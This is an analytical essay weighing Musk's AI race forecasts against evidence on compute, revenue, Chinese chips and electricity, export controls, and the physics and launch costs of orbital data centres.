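FutureSearch puts Google's capital spending at about $205 billion, presumably for 2026. For comparison, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of compute in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's chips, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026.

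Google's spending isn't directly comparable with those gigawatt figures, because much of it pays for computers that serve search, YouTube and cloud customers, including Anthropic. Like Anthropic, Google also rents compute from SpaceX, so it evidently has less spare compute than its budget suggests.

Google is not the only company spending at this rate. Amazon, which supplies Anthropic and owns part of it, spent more than $77 billion on buildings and equipment in one quarter (Linford, 2026, *Nasdaq falls 2.9% as AI buildout risk shifts to suppliers*). Over a year, that would come to more than $300 billion, though some of it goes on warehouses. Google probably has the most compute of the three, as Musk thought, but the other two can use a lot of other companies' compute.

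Who has the most users depends on what counts as using AI. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. The same month Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. A weekly count leaves out people who use ChatGPT only once or twice a month, so its lead over Gemini was larger than the gap between those two figures. But Google also puts AI-written answers above its search results, and by mid-2025 two billion people a month were seeing them. If reading one of those answers counts as using AI, Google already had the most users. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers and would come last on any such count.

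OpenAI and Anthropic lead Google in reported AI revenue, at least for now. Friar put OpenAI's annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) at more than $20 billion for 2025, and Anthropic reported a figure of $14 billion in February 2026. Google earns far more than both together, but mostly from advertising, and it doesn't report how much AI adds. If AI improves search, it might bring in billions in advertising revenue that wouldn't be counted as AI revenue.

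Investors seem to expect Anthropic to withstand its competitors. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion and raised $81 billion. Its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day, according to *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny* (Linford, 2026). But shareholders are betting on profits, and several AI companies could make large profits whichever of them has the best model.

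### What Google has that its rivals lack

The argument for Google is mostly about its other businesses, starting with chips. A company that buys chips from Nvidia also pays for Nvidia's profit. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), so the same budget should buy it more compute, and its engineers can plan chips and models together. With more compute, Google can train larger models or run a given model more cheaply.

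Google's prices fit this account. Neon cost $6.44 per task on Artificial Analysis' index and took about 21 minutes. By O'Shei's figures, Fable 5.2 scored four points higher but cost $26.54 and took 45 minutes. But a low price can also mean a thin profit margin. On GDPx, OpenAI's models gave the best results at almost every level of cost, even though OpenAI has had to buy most of its chips from others.

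So far Google has shared the advantage of its TPUs with a competitor, Anthropic. Renting them out brings Google money, but it also helps Anthropic train and run Claude, which is ahead of Gemini. Google could keep all its TPUs, but it would then lose a very large customer to Amazon or Nvidia, and it isn't obvious that the extra chips would help Gemini more than the lost income would hurt.

Google pays for all this with income from search. It can write off a failed training run against advertising income, while a start-up has to go back to its investors. If the race lasts ten years and includes a financial crisis, this could decide it, because Google could keep building when the others had to stop. There has been no such crisis yet. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, equal to nearly five months of Google's capital spending, and as long as investors are willing to provide that much, Google's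 advertising income is useful but not decisive.

Money hasn't kept Google's best people, either. In August, Axios reported an exodus of Google's AI talent, including its chief scientist. FutureSearch names Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper among those who left. Musk had said in February that people take their ideas with them. If so, Google's competitors benefit from what these researchers learned there.

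AI could also reduce the income from search. A person who gets a full answer at the top of the page has less reason to click on an advertisement below it. On 30 October Linford's newsletter ran the headline "Google's Own AI Answers Cost Alphabet $500 Billion". That is more than the 2025 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the figure must refer to the value of its shares, not lost sales. It still shows that some investors doubt the advertising money will keep coming.

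Data is the hardest advantage to assess. Google owns YouTube, has copied most of the public web for its search engine, and sees which results people choose. It could use video to teach a model how objects move, or use people's choices to teach it what a good answer looks like. Neon matched the best scores Artificial Analysis had measured on one test of visual reasoning, which is roughly where video data should help. But AI companies competed most intensely in 2026 over agents that write software. The most useful data for those agents is probably a record of programmers working with an agent and correcting it. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had more of that data because their coding tools became popular earlier.

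Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reported that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app when it came out. Everyone who used the app therefore got the new model without choosing it. Google can use its reach in a similar way in Search, Android, Chrome and Gmail. A model that is nearly as good as the best and already on the phone will suit most people, and their use brings in feedback and income for the next model.

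But a company with two billion people to serve needs a model that is cheap to run. Neon's prices per word are a quarter lower than Carbon's, and much of what Google released in mid-2026 was in its light Flash line. Anthropic can offer a slow and expensive model to the few customers who need it. Default placement also counts for little with those customers, who try several models and pay for the one that works. Google's reach could easily give it the most users, but it does much less to give Google the best model, except indirectly and over several years.

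### Musk's change of mind about Anthropic

In July 2026, Musk took back his September 2025 claim that Anthropic could never win. He was replying to a user who had said that he could "kill" the company if he wanted to. ChinaTechNews' *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026) quotes the post, in which he called Anthropic "obviously" the leader because "no company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos is the same model as Fable with fewer restrictions, and that only approved organisations can use it. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX, so Musk could cut it off, but he also promised not to do so in a way that hurt it badly.

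"Obviously" was a little strong, because FutureSearch's mid-year figures put Fable 5 at 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159 on Epoch's index, and scores move by more than that when Epoch refits them. But Google's best model was then at 156, so Musk was right that Google, his pick to win in the West, was not in the lead.

The post Musk took back was about who could win, as was his March forecast. He could have written in July that Anthropic was ahead but would still lose. Instead he said he had been wrong, and so accepted that Anthropic might win.

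So he may have picked Google from a list that left out one of the two strongest candidates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in March he gave Google a 60 per cent chance of winning in the West, OpenAI 40 and Anthropic none. If he now gives Anthropic 40 per cent and reduces the others in proportion, Google has 36 and OpenAI 24, so Google is no longer the favourite even though its chances relative to OpenAI haven't changed.

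## Will China win on Earth?

The case for China starts with electricity, but a lead in AI also takes factories for servers and electrical equipment, AI chips, and people who can train good models. China has the power stations, can build more of them quickly, and has most of the factories. Its models are only months behind, but it doesn't have enough chips and probably won't before the 2030s. Outside the West, China could win much sooner, with models that anyone can download.

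### Electricity and the speed of building

China used 10,573 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and the United States used 4,536, according to figures from the energy think tank Ember in Switchgear Magazine. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) Chinese consumption grew by 503 terawatt-hours that year, equivalent to a constant demand of 57 gigawatts. For comparison, the world's data centres used 788 terawatt-hours, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*.

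Musk tends to overstate this advantage a little. In February he told Dwarkesh Patel that China's electricity output would pass three times America's in 2026. Three times what America used in 2025 is about 13,600 terawatt-hours, 29 per cent more than China used that year, and Chinese output is growing much more slowly than that. In July he said, more accurately, that China had more electricity than the United States, Europe and India combined. Carbon Brief reports the same from the Energy Institute's data, but for the European Union rather than Europe.

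China is further ahead in building new capacity. It had 4,160 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, 10.9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). That is an increase of about 409 gigawatts. American developers added 53 gigawatts in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned 86 for 2026, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics office. But 24 of those 86 gigawatts are batteries, which don't generate electricity. Excluding batteries, China added between six and seven times as much as America planned to. Even without its new solar and wind, China added about 105 gigawatts, more than the whole American plan.

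China generates much less electricity than its capacity suggests, though. Its plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours between January and October, about a third of the time and 214 hours less than in the same months of 2025, National Business Daily's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026) reported. One reason is that China keeps adding solar panels, which generate nothing at night. Another is slow growth in demand. Generation by large producers rose only 1.8 per cent over those ten months, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026).

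Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) found that Chinese generation from fossil fuels fell by 56 terawatt-hours in 2025, because new solar and other clean power more than covered the growth in demand. So China probably has coal plants that could run more than they do, which is useful for AI because a new data centre there needn't wait for a new power station.

### Factories and chips

China is also strong in the industries that supply data centres. Musk told Patel he guessed that China refines roughly twice as much ore as the rest of the world combined, and about 98 per cent of the gallium, a metal he said goes into solar cells. John Collison said China can't make turbine engines or chips at the highest standard. China can still build solar, wind and coal plants without the best turbines, but it has no such substitute for chips.

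Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is held back mainly by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A processor that has to wait for data wastes most of its speed. Even that output depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory and slower substitutes. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

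SemiAnalysis's figures look far more hopeful for China. It estimated that SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of them a year. But SemiAnalysis was counting dies, the bare pieces of silicon that become processors, while Epoch was counting the computing power of finished chips, so China could have plenty of dies and still be short of AI chips.

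Huawei's chips are also slow to make and weaker than Nvidia's. It takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate in The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. The 950PR, of which Huawei hopes to make 750,000 this year, performs somewhere between Nvidia's H100 and H200, both of which Nvidia has since replaced. Huawei compensates by linking many processors together, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system. Tom's Hardware puts that system's power draw at nearly four times that of Nvidia's comparable system. China's electricity helps Chinese companies run such inefficient machines, but linking more processors also uses more chips, which China lacks.

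In 2025 China still imported most of its AI chips. Of the roughly 4 million sold there, Nvidia supplied 2.2 million and Chinese makers 1.65 million, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. These figures count weak and strong chips equally, so they overstate the Chinese makers' share of computing power.

China now has around 11 per cent of the world's AI compute, measured in gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which takes the figure from Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips. Its share of actual computing is probably lower, because Chinese chips do less work per gigawatt. An earlier Epoch AI survey gave China 15 per cent and the United States about three-quarters in May 2025, but it measured the performance of large clusters by country, so the two figures for China don't show a trend.

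Even so, China's share of the world's AI compute may well be falling. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of that compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If Nvidia makes a similar share of the new chips, Huawei's output comes to about 2.5 per cent of the world's new compute this year. The AI Track expects Huawei to have 60 per cent of the Chinese market by December, so all the chips sold in China would make up about 4 per cent of the new compute, compared with the 11 per cent of existing compute that China holds. This is a rough calculation, and it leaves out smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

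### What the export controls do

American export controls restrict China at several stages of chipmaking. Nvidia cannot sell its latest chips there. Chinese designers cannot have their most advanced AI chips made in factories abroad, which rules out TSMC. The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory sold by itself. ASML cannot sell China its most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits onto silicon, so SMIC has to use older equipment.

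The argument in late 2025 was about the H200. Chris McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), wanted to keep the controls and pointed out that the H200 was far better for training AI than anything else available in China. Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found that Huawei's Ascend 910C, then the best Chinese chip, performed 60 per cent as well as an H100.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* reported that shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China had stalled by the spring of 2026, and another Tom's Hardware headline put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. US export controls were partly responsible, but the Chinese government was also pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, with a target of meeting up to 80 per cent of demand with them. So some of China's shortage is its own government's choice and might continue even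 if America lifted the controls.

People disagree about whether the controls work. McGuire sees the weakness of Huawei's chips as a reason to keep the controls. Epoch's forecast supports him. It has Huawei's chips trailing Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030, even if Huawei and China's memory makers meet all their targets. Critics can point to Huawei's AI chip sales, which it expected to reach $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, in a market where Nvidia once claimed 95 per cent. That money pays for better chips, and Huawei might not have earned it if its customers could have bought from Nvidia.

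Musk's view is closer to the critics'. In July he told The Economist (*Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*) that China would eventually build its own lithography machines and was "closer than most people realise" to doing so, though he gave no date. Huawei's sales don't show that it is catching up, because its customers have almost no other suppliers to choose from. Still, both sides could be right, because the controls may hold China back until 2030 and also leave it with a complete chip industry afterwards. The outcome would then depend on how much of the race is over by 2030.

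### When electricity would start to matter

Europe 2031's forecast makes it possible to estimate how much power each country will need. It gives Europe 21 gigawatts of AI compute in 2031, or about 5 per cent of the total, which implies roughly 420 gigawatts worldwide. It assumes that China will have 15 per cent and countries other than the United States, China and Europe's about 11, which leaves around 69 per cent for the United States. If all those chips ran at full power all year, they would use this much electricity:

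| | AI compute in 2031 | Electricity per year | Share of the country's 2025 consumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 63 GW | 550 TWh | 5% |
| United States | 290 GW | 2,540 TWh | 56% |

Musk's worry about American electricity looks reasonable on these numbers. The US could easily fall short if its consumption has to rise by half in five years for one industry. China would need only about as much extra power as it added in 2025. If it somehow had enough chips to use 290 gigawatts, it could power them with about five years of growth at that pace.

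But with 63 gigawatts' worth of chips, China would lead only if America couldn't power that many. American developers planned to add about 62 gigawatts of generation in 2026 alone, although most of it is solar, and the gas-fired generators that Dylan Patel tracks would add to that. A power shortage could make America's lead much smaller than its chip supply would allow, but it could hardly put China ahead unless China also had several times as many chips as Europe 2031 forecasts.

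### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch measures how long after an American model a Chinese one first reaches the same score on its capabilities index. The average gap is seven months, a little shorter than the nine in Peter Wildeford's March ranking. It is also no longer than the delay that Google, Musk's pick for the West, had in November with Gemini 4 Argon.

Stanford's AI Index says instead that the gap has "effectively closed", as Webull reports, with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead of China's in March. That figure comes from votes on Arena, whose rating scale has an arbitrary zero, so a percentage lead doesn't mean much. The lead is about 40 points, which means Anthropic's model would win around 56 votes in 100 against China's. The website *US vs China* compares the 2.7 per cent with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in early 2023, but Arena ratings aren't percentages,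 and the earlier gaps probably come from other tests.

The AI Index also says that American and Chinese models have traded the lead since early 2025, while Epoch's index shows that every frontier model since 2023 has come from America. Both can be true, because several models now answer Arena voters' everyday questions well, and Epoch's index depends more on hard problems. Epoch's index matters more for a race to build the most capable AI, though I expect Arena is a better guide for selling chatbots.

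Neither method counts unreleased models. When The Economist's editor suggested in July that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was almost as good as Fable, Musk agreed that it was "getting quite close". He added that Mythos, the model behind Fable, was ready in February and that Anthropic must by now have something much better, according to a transcript by Cockatoo, a transcription service. If he is right, Moonshot was approaching in July a level that Anthropic had reached five months earlier, and was further behind the best American model than public releases suggested.

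Musk said that if Chinese companies do so well with little compute, "there's a good chance that they would be the leaders" with a lot of it. That doesn't quite follow. Followers are efficient partly because they can copy the leaders, and a Chinese company in first place would lose that advantage. A developer in second place can read what the leaders publish, avoid their failed experiments and train its model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this with stolen data, which Beijing denies.

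China's compute is also spread over many companies. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that Huawei's chips were too scattered among developers, and too often defective, for training at the frontier. A country with a tenth of the world's compute could have one developer near the front if that developer had most of that share.

### Open models and the rest of the world

The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese. American companies mostly keep the parameters of their best models private and charge for access. In July 2026 several heads of American AI companies issued coordinated statements supporting open-weight AI, saying that "the United States should lead in building it". *Elon Musk: China may become world leader in AI* (2026), on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, took this as a sign of fear that China would lead instead.

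This could give China a kind of win even while its best models trail the frontier. A bank in Brazil or a ministry in Kenya can run a Chinese model on its own computers, adapt it to its own language and keep its data at home. A model seven months behind is good enough for most of a bank's or ministry's work. Some officials in the Trump administration wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese models, but as Musk told The Economist, such a ban would not bind anyone else.

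The blog compares this with electric cars. America keeps Chinese ones out with a 100 per cent tariff, but China still makes three-quarters of the world's electric cars. The comparison is good up to a point, but a Chinese factory earns money from every car it sells, while someone who downloads a Chinese model may pay the developer nothing and run it on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre. China can't easily supply the chips as well, because it doesn't have enough for itself.

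Nobody can count the users accurately either, since a downloaded model can run without its maker knowing. But if "on Earth" only means outside the West, China could win there through widespread use of its models, even if the supply of chips doesn't change.

### Could America's lead grow before power runs short?

The best reply to Musk is that America's current lead in chips and models might help it get further ahead. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute, which trains better models. They also do some of the research for the next models and help engineers design the next chips. If this loop is strong, America could be too far ahead by 2030 for China's electricity to matter.

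There is evidence for the first part of the loop. Epoch AI reports that growing revenue and funding have let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their compute faster than the world as a whole. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although these figures exclude the Chinese state's heavy spending. It would also be hard for China to catch up because world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. To go from 11 per cent of the total to half in five years, China would have to expand its compute about fivefold a year while everyone else's continued to grow 3.3-fold.

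However, America's lead in models hasn't compounded so far. It has had several times China's compute throughout, yet Chinese developers have been only months behind. Epoch also expects the loop to reach a limit. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute, and once they have most of it, they can only grow as fast as the world makes chips. If American progress slowed for that reason, China would have time to solve its memory problem and then its lithography problem, and its electricity would matter a lot.

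McGuire's and Epoch's work on chips therefore supports an American lead until about 2030, and Musk's argument is mostly about what happens after that, so they disagree less than it seems. It is unclear whether AI will speed up AI research enough in the next four years to make the lead permanent, but the steady seven-month gap is some evidence that it hasn't started to.

### Musk's changing view of China

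Musk has predicted Chinese success with varying confidence, and his reasons have shifted from chips to electricity. On Ted Cruz's podcast he said "I think America is likely to win" over the next few years, and that the outcome after that would depend on who controlled the factories that make AI chips. The News International's *Elon Musk says one factor could decide who wins AI race* (2026) reported this in September 2026 as if it were new, but the interview dates from March 2025. It took place at the White House, according to Verdict with Ted Cruz's *Part 2*, and in The Singju Post's transcript Cruz gives Musk's age as 53, an age he had passed more than a year before September 2026. The interview therefore records his view a year before the forecast and doesn't show that he changed his mind afterwards.

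In August 2025 Musk called China his toughest competitor. By January 2026 he had gone much further, telling the *Moonshots* podcast that, on current trends, China would "far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute", as quoted in Briefly's *Elon Musk says China will 'far exceed the rest of the world'*. He expected China to have more electricity than anyone else and probably more chips. Current trends favour China in electricity but not in chips.

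Musk made his forecast two months later, on 19 March. He was more careful in the July interview, saying there was a "good chance" that Chinese companies would lead "at some point". He accurately described the limits as electricity outside China and chips inside it, though even outside China he thought power was only "slightly more" of a constraint than chips. His post of 20 August, which ranked China first among competitors, was a reply to someone who had brought up his 2011 prediction that the endgame in rockets would be "all about China".

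On 6 November Musk connected China with his own business, telling the investor Ron Baron that he thought putting AI in space was the only way to compete with China (quoted in Russian in Mironov, 2026, *Маск предложил перенести ИИ в космос для конкуренции с Китаем*). In the same conversation, he said there wasn't enough power on the ground to add even 200 gigawatts of AI a year (Rogers, 2026, *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference*).

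That is plausible for America but less clear for China, which added 409 gigawatts of capacity in a year. At the average rate China's plants ran, that would give about 135 gigawatts of continuous power, and somewhat less because so much of it is solar. But "the only way" is too strong, because America could also compete by building gas plants and keeping its lead in chips, which is roughly what it is doing. Orbit would help only with electricity, where America is weaker, and China is launching computing satellites too.

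## How a data centre in orbit would work and what it would cost

An orbital data centre is a group of satellites that carry AI chips, run on sunlight and send results to Earth. Its owner pays no electricity bill, but has to pay for rockets and for satellites that nobody can repair. SemiAnalysis estimates that, at 2026 prices, computing in orbit costs more than four times as much as computing on the ground. Musk expects orbit to be cheaper by early 2029 at the latest. For that, SpaceX would need much cheaper launches, as well as satellites that are far lighter and cheaper than most outsiders expect.

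### From sunlight to waste heat

Near the Earth, a surface that faces the Sun receives about 1,361 watts per square metre. A very good solar panel turns 30 per cent of that into electricity. Take a satellite with 100 kilowatts of chips, somewhat less than one of Nvidia's GB300 server racks draws. Its panels need an area of

$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.30\times 1{,}361}\approx 245\ \text{m}^2$$

which is slightly smaller than a tennis court. Cheaper panels would have to be bigger. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Google's paper on Project Suncatcher, assume an efficiency of 22 per cent for Starlink's panels and lose a tenth of the area to gaps between cells. At that rate 100 kilowatts takes about 370 square metres.

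The chips turn practically all of this electricity into heat. A data centre on the ground passes its heat to air or water. A satellite has neither around it, so the cold of space is little help, and the only way to lose heat is to radiate it as infrared light. Pumps carry coolant from the chips to a large flat panel, the radiator. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that each square metre of a two-sided radiator sheds:

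$$2\varepsilon\sigma T^4$$

*T* is the radiator's temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and ε, the emissivity, is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect one. At 330 kelvin (57 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, a square metre radiates about 1,210 watts. The satellite therefore needs about 83 square metres of radiator, a third of the area of its panels.

This figure doesn't include the heat that the radiator absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. If it absorbed 200 watts per square metre, it would have to be 99 square metres. Its temperature matters more, because the heat it emits rises with the fourth power of its temperature. At 300 kelvin, it would have to be 121 square metres even if it absorbed no heat. The research organisation Forethought thinks the coolant can't be hotter than 40 to 60 °C if it is to keep the chips cool enough, so 330 kelvin (57 °C)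 is near the limit.

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that carbon-fibre radiators could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with 13 for those on the International Space Station. Critics often point to the station's radiators, which shed only 70 kilowatts from 325 square metres, according to SemiAnalysis's *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026). But the coolant leaves those radiators at about −40 °C, and engineers designed the system in the 1990s with little reason to save weight.

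That would make cooling possible, but the radiator would still add significant weight. At 175 watts per kilogram, a radiator for 100 kilowatts weighs about 570 kilograms. The plan in SpaceX's share prospectus allows about a tonne for the whole satellite, including panels, chips and engines. At 360 watts per kilogram, the radiator would weigh about 280 kilograms, but nobody has flown radiators that light on the scale a data centre needs.

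SpaceX's first design, AI1, has 150 kilowatts of computing power and a liquid-cooled radiator, according to The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026). TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) gives the satellite's size as 20 metres tall and 70 metres across. That size is plausible, because by the arithmetic above the satellite needs about 370 square metres of panels, which would fit on a strip 70 metres long and a little over five metres wide.

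Tomaswick (2026) reports in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* that Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, thinks companies are basing whole business plans on calculations as rough as these. Turyshev expects it to be a long time before the technology can really exploit the sunlight in orbit. The rough figures show that no law of physics forbids a 100-kilowatt satellite, but not that anyone can build one cheaply.

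### Staying in the sunlight

Most satellites in low orbit spend about 40 per cent of their time in the Earth's shadow. An AI satellite in such an orbit would need batteries big enough to run all its chips in the dark, and extra panels to charge them. SpaceX and Google want to avoid this by using a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night. There the Sun is always off to one side, so the Earth rarely blocks it.

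A satellite can't normally stay above that line. Its orbit keeps the same orientation in space while the Earth travels round the Sun, so after three months it would be flying over places where it is noon and midnight. But the Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane of the orbit. To a good approximation the rate is

$$-\frac{3}{2}J_2\left(\frac{R}{a}\right)^2 n\cos i$$

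where *R* is the Earth's radius, *a* the radius of the orbit, *n* the satellite's angular speed, *i* the angle between the orbit and the equator, and *J*₂ (about 0.00108) the strength of the bulge's effect. The plane has to turn once a year, or just under one degree a day. At 650 kilometres, the height in Google's design, this happens when *i* is about 98 degrees, which takes the satellite nearly over the poles. Such an orbit still passes through up to 35 minutes of shadow a day, as Nishball and colleagues note, so the satellite needs a small battery.

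SpaceX expects a solar panel in orbit to produce more than five times as much energy per square metre as one on the ground. Forethought estimates three to five times as much, and Google up to eight. These figures can all be right, because Google's baseline is a panel at middle latitudes and Forethought's is a panel at a good site for solar power.

Room above the line between day and night is limited, though. SpaceX has also asked to use orbits tilted at 30 degrees to the equator, where satellites would regularly pass through Earth's shadow. Those satellites would need big batteries or have to stop working for part of each orbit.

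### Moving the data

A question for a model in orbit would travel through SpaceX's existing Starlink network. A ground station would send it by radio to a Starlink satellite, which would pass it by laser to an AI satellite, and the answer would come back the same way. A low satellite is above any one ground station for only five to seven minutes at a time, so the signal often has to hop between several satellites. This can add 30 to 80 milliseconds each way, which a user wouldn't notice when a chatbot takes several seconds to answer.

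Connecting the AI satellites to each other is much harder. The largest models run on many chips at once, and during training thousands of chips exchange results at every step. Each of Google's TPUs can send hundreds of gigabits per second to its neighbours, while a Starlink laser carries about 100 gigabits per second for a whole satellite.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose to fly the satellites very close together because a laser beam spreads out, so the light that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance. Over 5,000 kilometres, a 5-watt laser delivers at best 1.6 millionths of a watt. The fast optical equipment in data centres on the ground needs about 150 times more. Within roughly 300 kilometres, there is enough light to send 24 colours at once, which would carry about 10 terabits per second, the amount they think each link needs. At 320 metres, there is room for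 16 beams side by side.

Their example is a cluster of 81 satellites with a radius of one kilometre, in which neighbours are 100 to 200 metres apart. The satellites follow slightly different orbits that all take the same time, so the cluster stays together with almost no use of engines. Its shape changes twice per orbit. The Earth's bulge gradually distorts the cluster, but they calculate that the satellites can correct this with very little fuel.

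The evidence that this design would work is thin. The formation exists only in simulations, and no satellite constellation had flown so close together when the paper was written. A laboratory test reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction through open air, well short of 10 terabits. The cluster would also be small. If each of the 81 satellites had 100 kilowatts of chips, the total would be about 8 megawatts, less than a hundredth of what SpaceX runs in and around Memphis. The number of satellites grows with the square of the cluster's radius, so a gigawatt would need about 10,000 satellites in a cluster with a radius of 11 kilometres.

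Other designs avoid the lasers. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a single long satellite that combines solar panels, chips and radiators in one structure, with copper cables carrying 800 gigabits per second over half a metre. The start-up Starcloud wants to dock modules of about 40 megawatts to a central spine, which would solve the problem completely but requires assembly in orbit on a scale that nobody has tried. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) instead proposes using separate satellites near the users for quick requests and close formations for heavy computing.

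Running a finished model needs much less of this communication, because each request is independent and one satellite can often handle it alone. Forethought therefore expects orbital data centres to run models at first and leave the training of frontier models to the ground. This only partly weakens Musk's case, since he told Dwarkesh Patel that most AI compute would go to running models. SpaceX would still need large data centres on Earth to train Grok, where its rockets give it no special advantage.

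### What SpaceX asked for

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to operate up to a million satellites. The application, set out in the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), describes satellites that would fly at heights from 500 to 2,000 kilometres and communicate mostly by laser. SpaceX asked for exemptions from the rules requiring operators to launch their satellites on schedule and put up a financial bond. It described the system as a first step towards a civilisation that can use all of the Sun's power. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the FCC has since licensed the system.

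Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) reported that SpaceX had about 9,400 working satellites when it applied to launch a million, more than a hundred times as many. The application used figures that Musk repeated in February: a million tonnes of satellites a year at 100 kilowatts per tonne, or 100 gigawatts a year. Space Connect reports that SpaceX envisaged its new rocket, Starship, carrying 200 tonnes per flight and flying as often as once an hour. A million tonnes a year would take 5,000 such flights, or about 14 a day. In March SpaceX (2026) told objectors that Starship could put "millions of tons of mass per year" into orbit.

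The same figures appear in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, which gives "over 100 kilowatts" per tonne. That would be at most 10 kilograms per kilowatt. A million tonnes is about 450 times what SpaceX launched in 2025.

A million satellites isn't enough for this plan unless they get much bigger. A million AI1 satellites would have 150 gigawatts, so at 100 gigawatts a year SpaceX would use up its permission in 18 months. If the satellites last five years, as Starlink's do, the total would level off at 500 gigawatts, because later launches would only replace old satellites. Reaching that total would take more than three million AI1 satellites. SpaceX mentions "potentially millions of satellites" in the prospectus.

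### What a launch would have to cost

At SpaceX's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, launching a kilowatt would cost $15,000 at today's price of about $1,500 per kilogram, or $2,000 at $200 per kilogram. Powering a kilowatt on the ground for five years costs about $2,600 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. So if SpaceX achieved both that weight and the $200 price, launching a kilowatt would cost less than powering it on Earth for five years.

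The weight is the less certain of the two. Google estimates that a current SpaceX Starlink satellite, which carries no AI chips, weighs 575 kilograms and has panels that produce 28 kilowatts, or 20.5 kilograms per kilowatt. *The $200/kg Threshold* (Harper, 2026) gives a range of 21 to 78 kilograms per kilowatt for an AI satellite, with 41.4 for its reference design. SemiAnalysis's launch budget implies 29 to 37. In Forethought's slow scenario, 1,095 Starship launches carry 4 gigawatts, which works out to 41 kilograms per kilowatt if each launch carries 150 tonnes.

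| Launch cost per kilowatt | 10 kg (SpaceX's plan) | 20.5 kg (Starlink today) | 41.4 kg (Harper's reference) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| at $1,500 per kg | $15,000 | $30,800 | $62,100 |
| at $200 per kg | $2,000 | $4,100 | $8,300 |
| at $50 per kg | $500 | $1,000 | $2,100 |

For Harper's reference design, the launch price would have to fall to about $63 per kilogram for a launch to cost no more than five years of electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Harper thinks that at roughly $200 per kilogram, launch cost alone no longer decides whether orbital data centres make economic sense, but that figure doesn't account for power, cooling, radiation and communications.

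Google took the $200 threshold from SpaceX and others. At that threshold, launching a satellite like Starlink would cost about $810 per kilowatt a year, while American data centres spend between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt a year on power. The two costs are similar, but Google's comparison leaves out the cost of the satellite, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stress that it isn't a full economic analysis.

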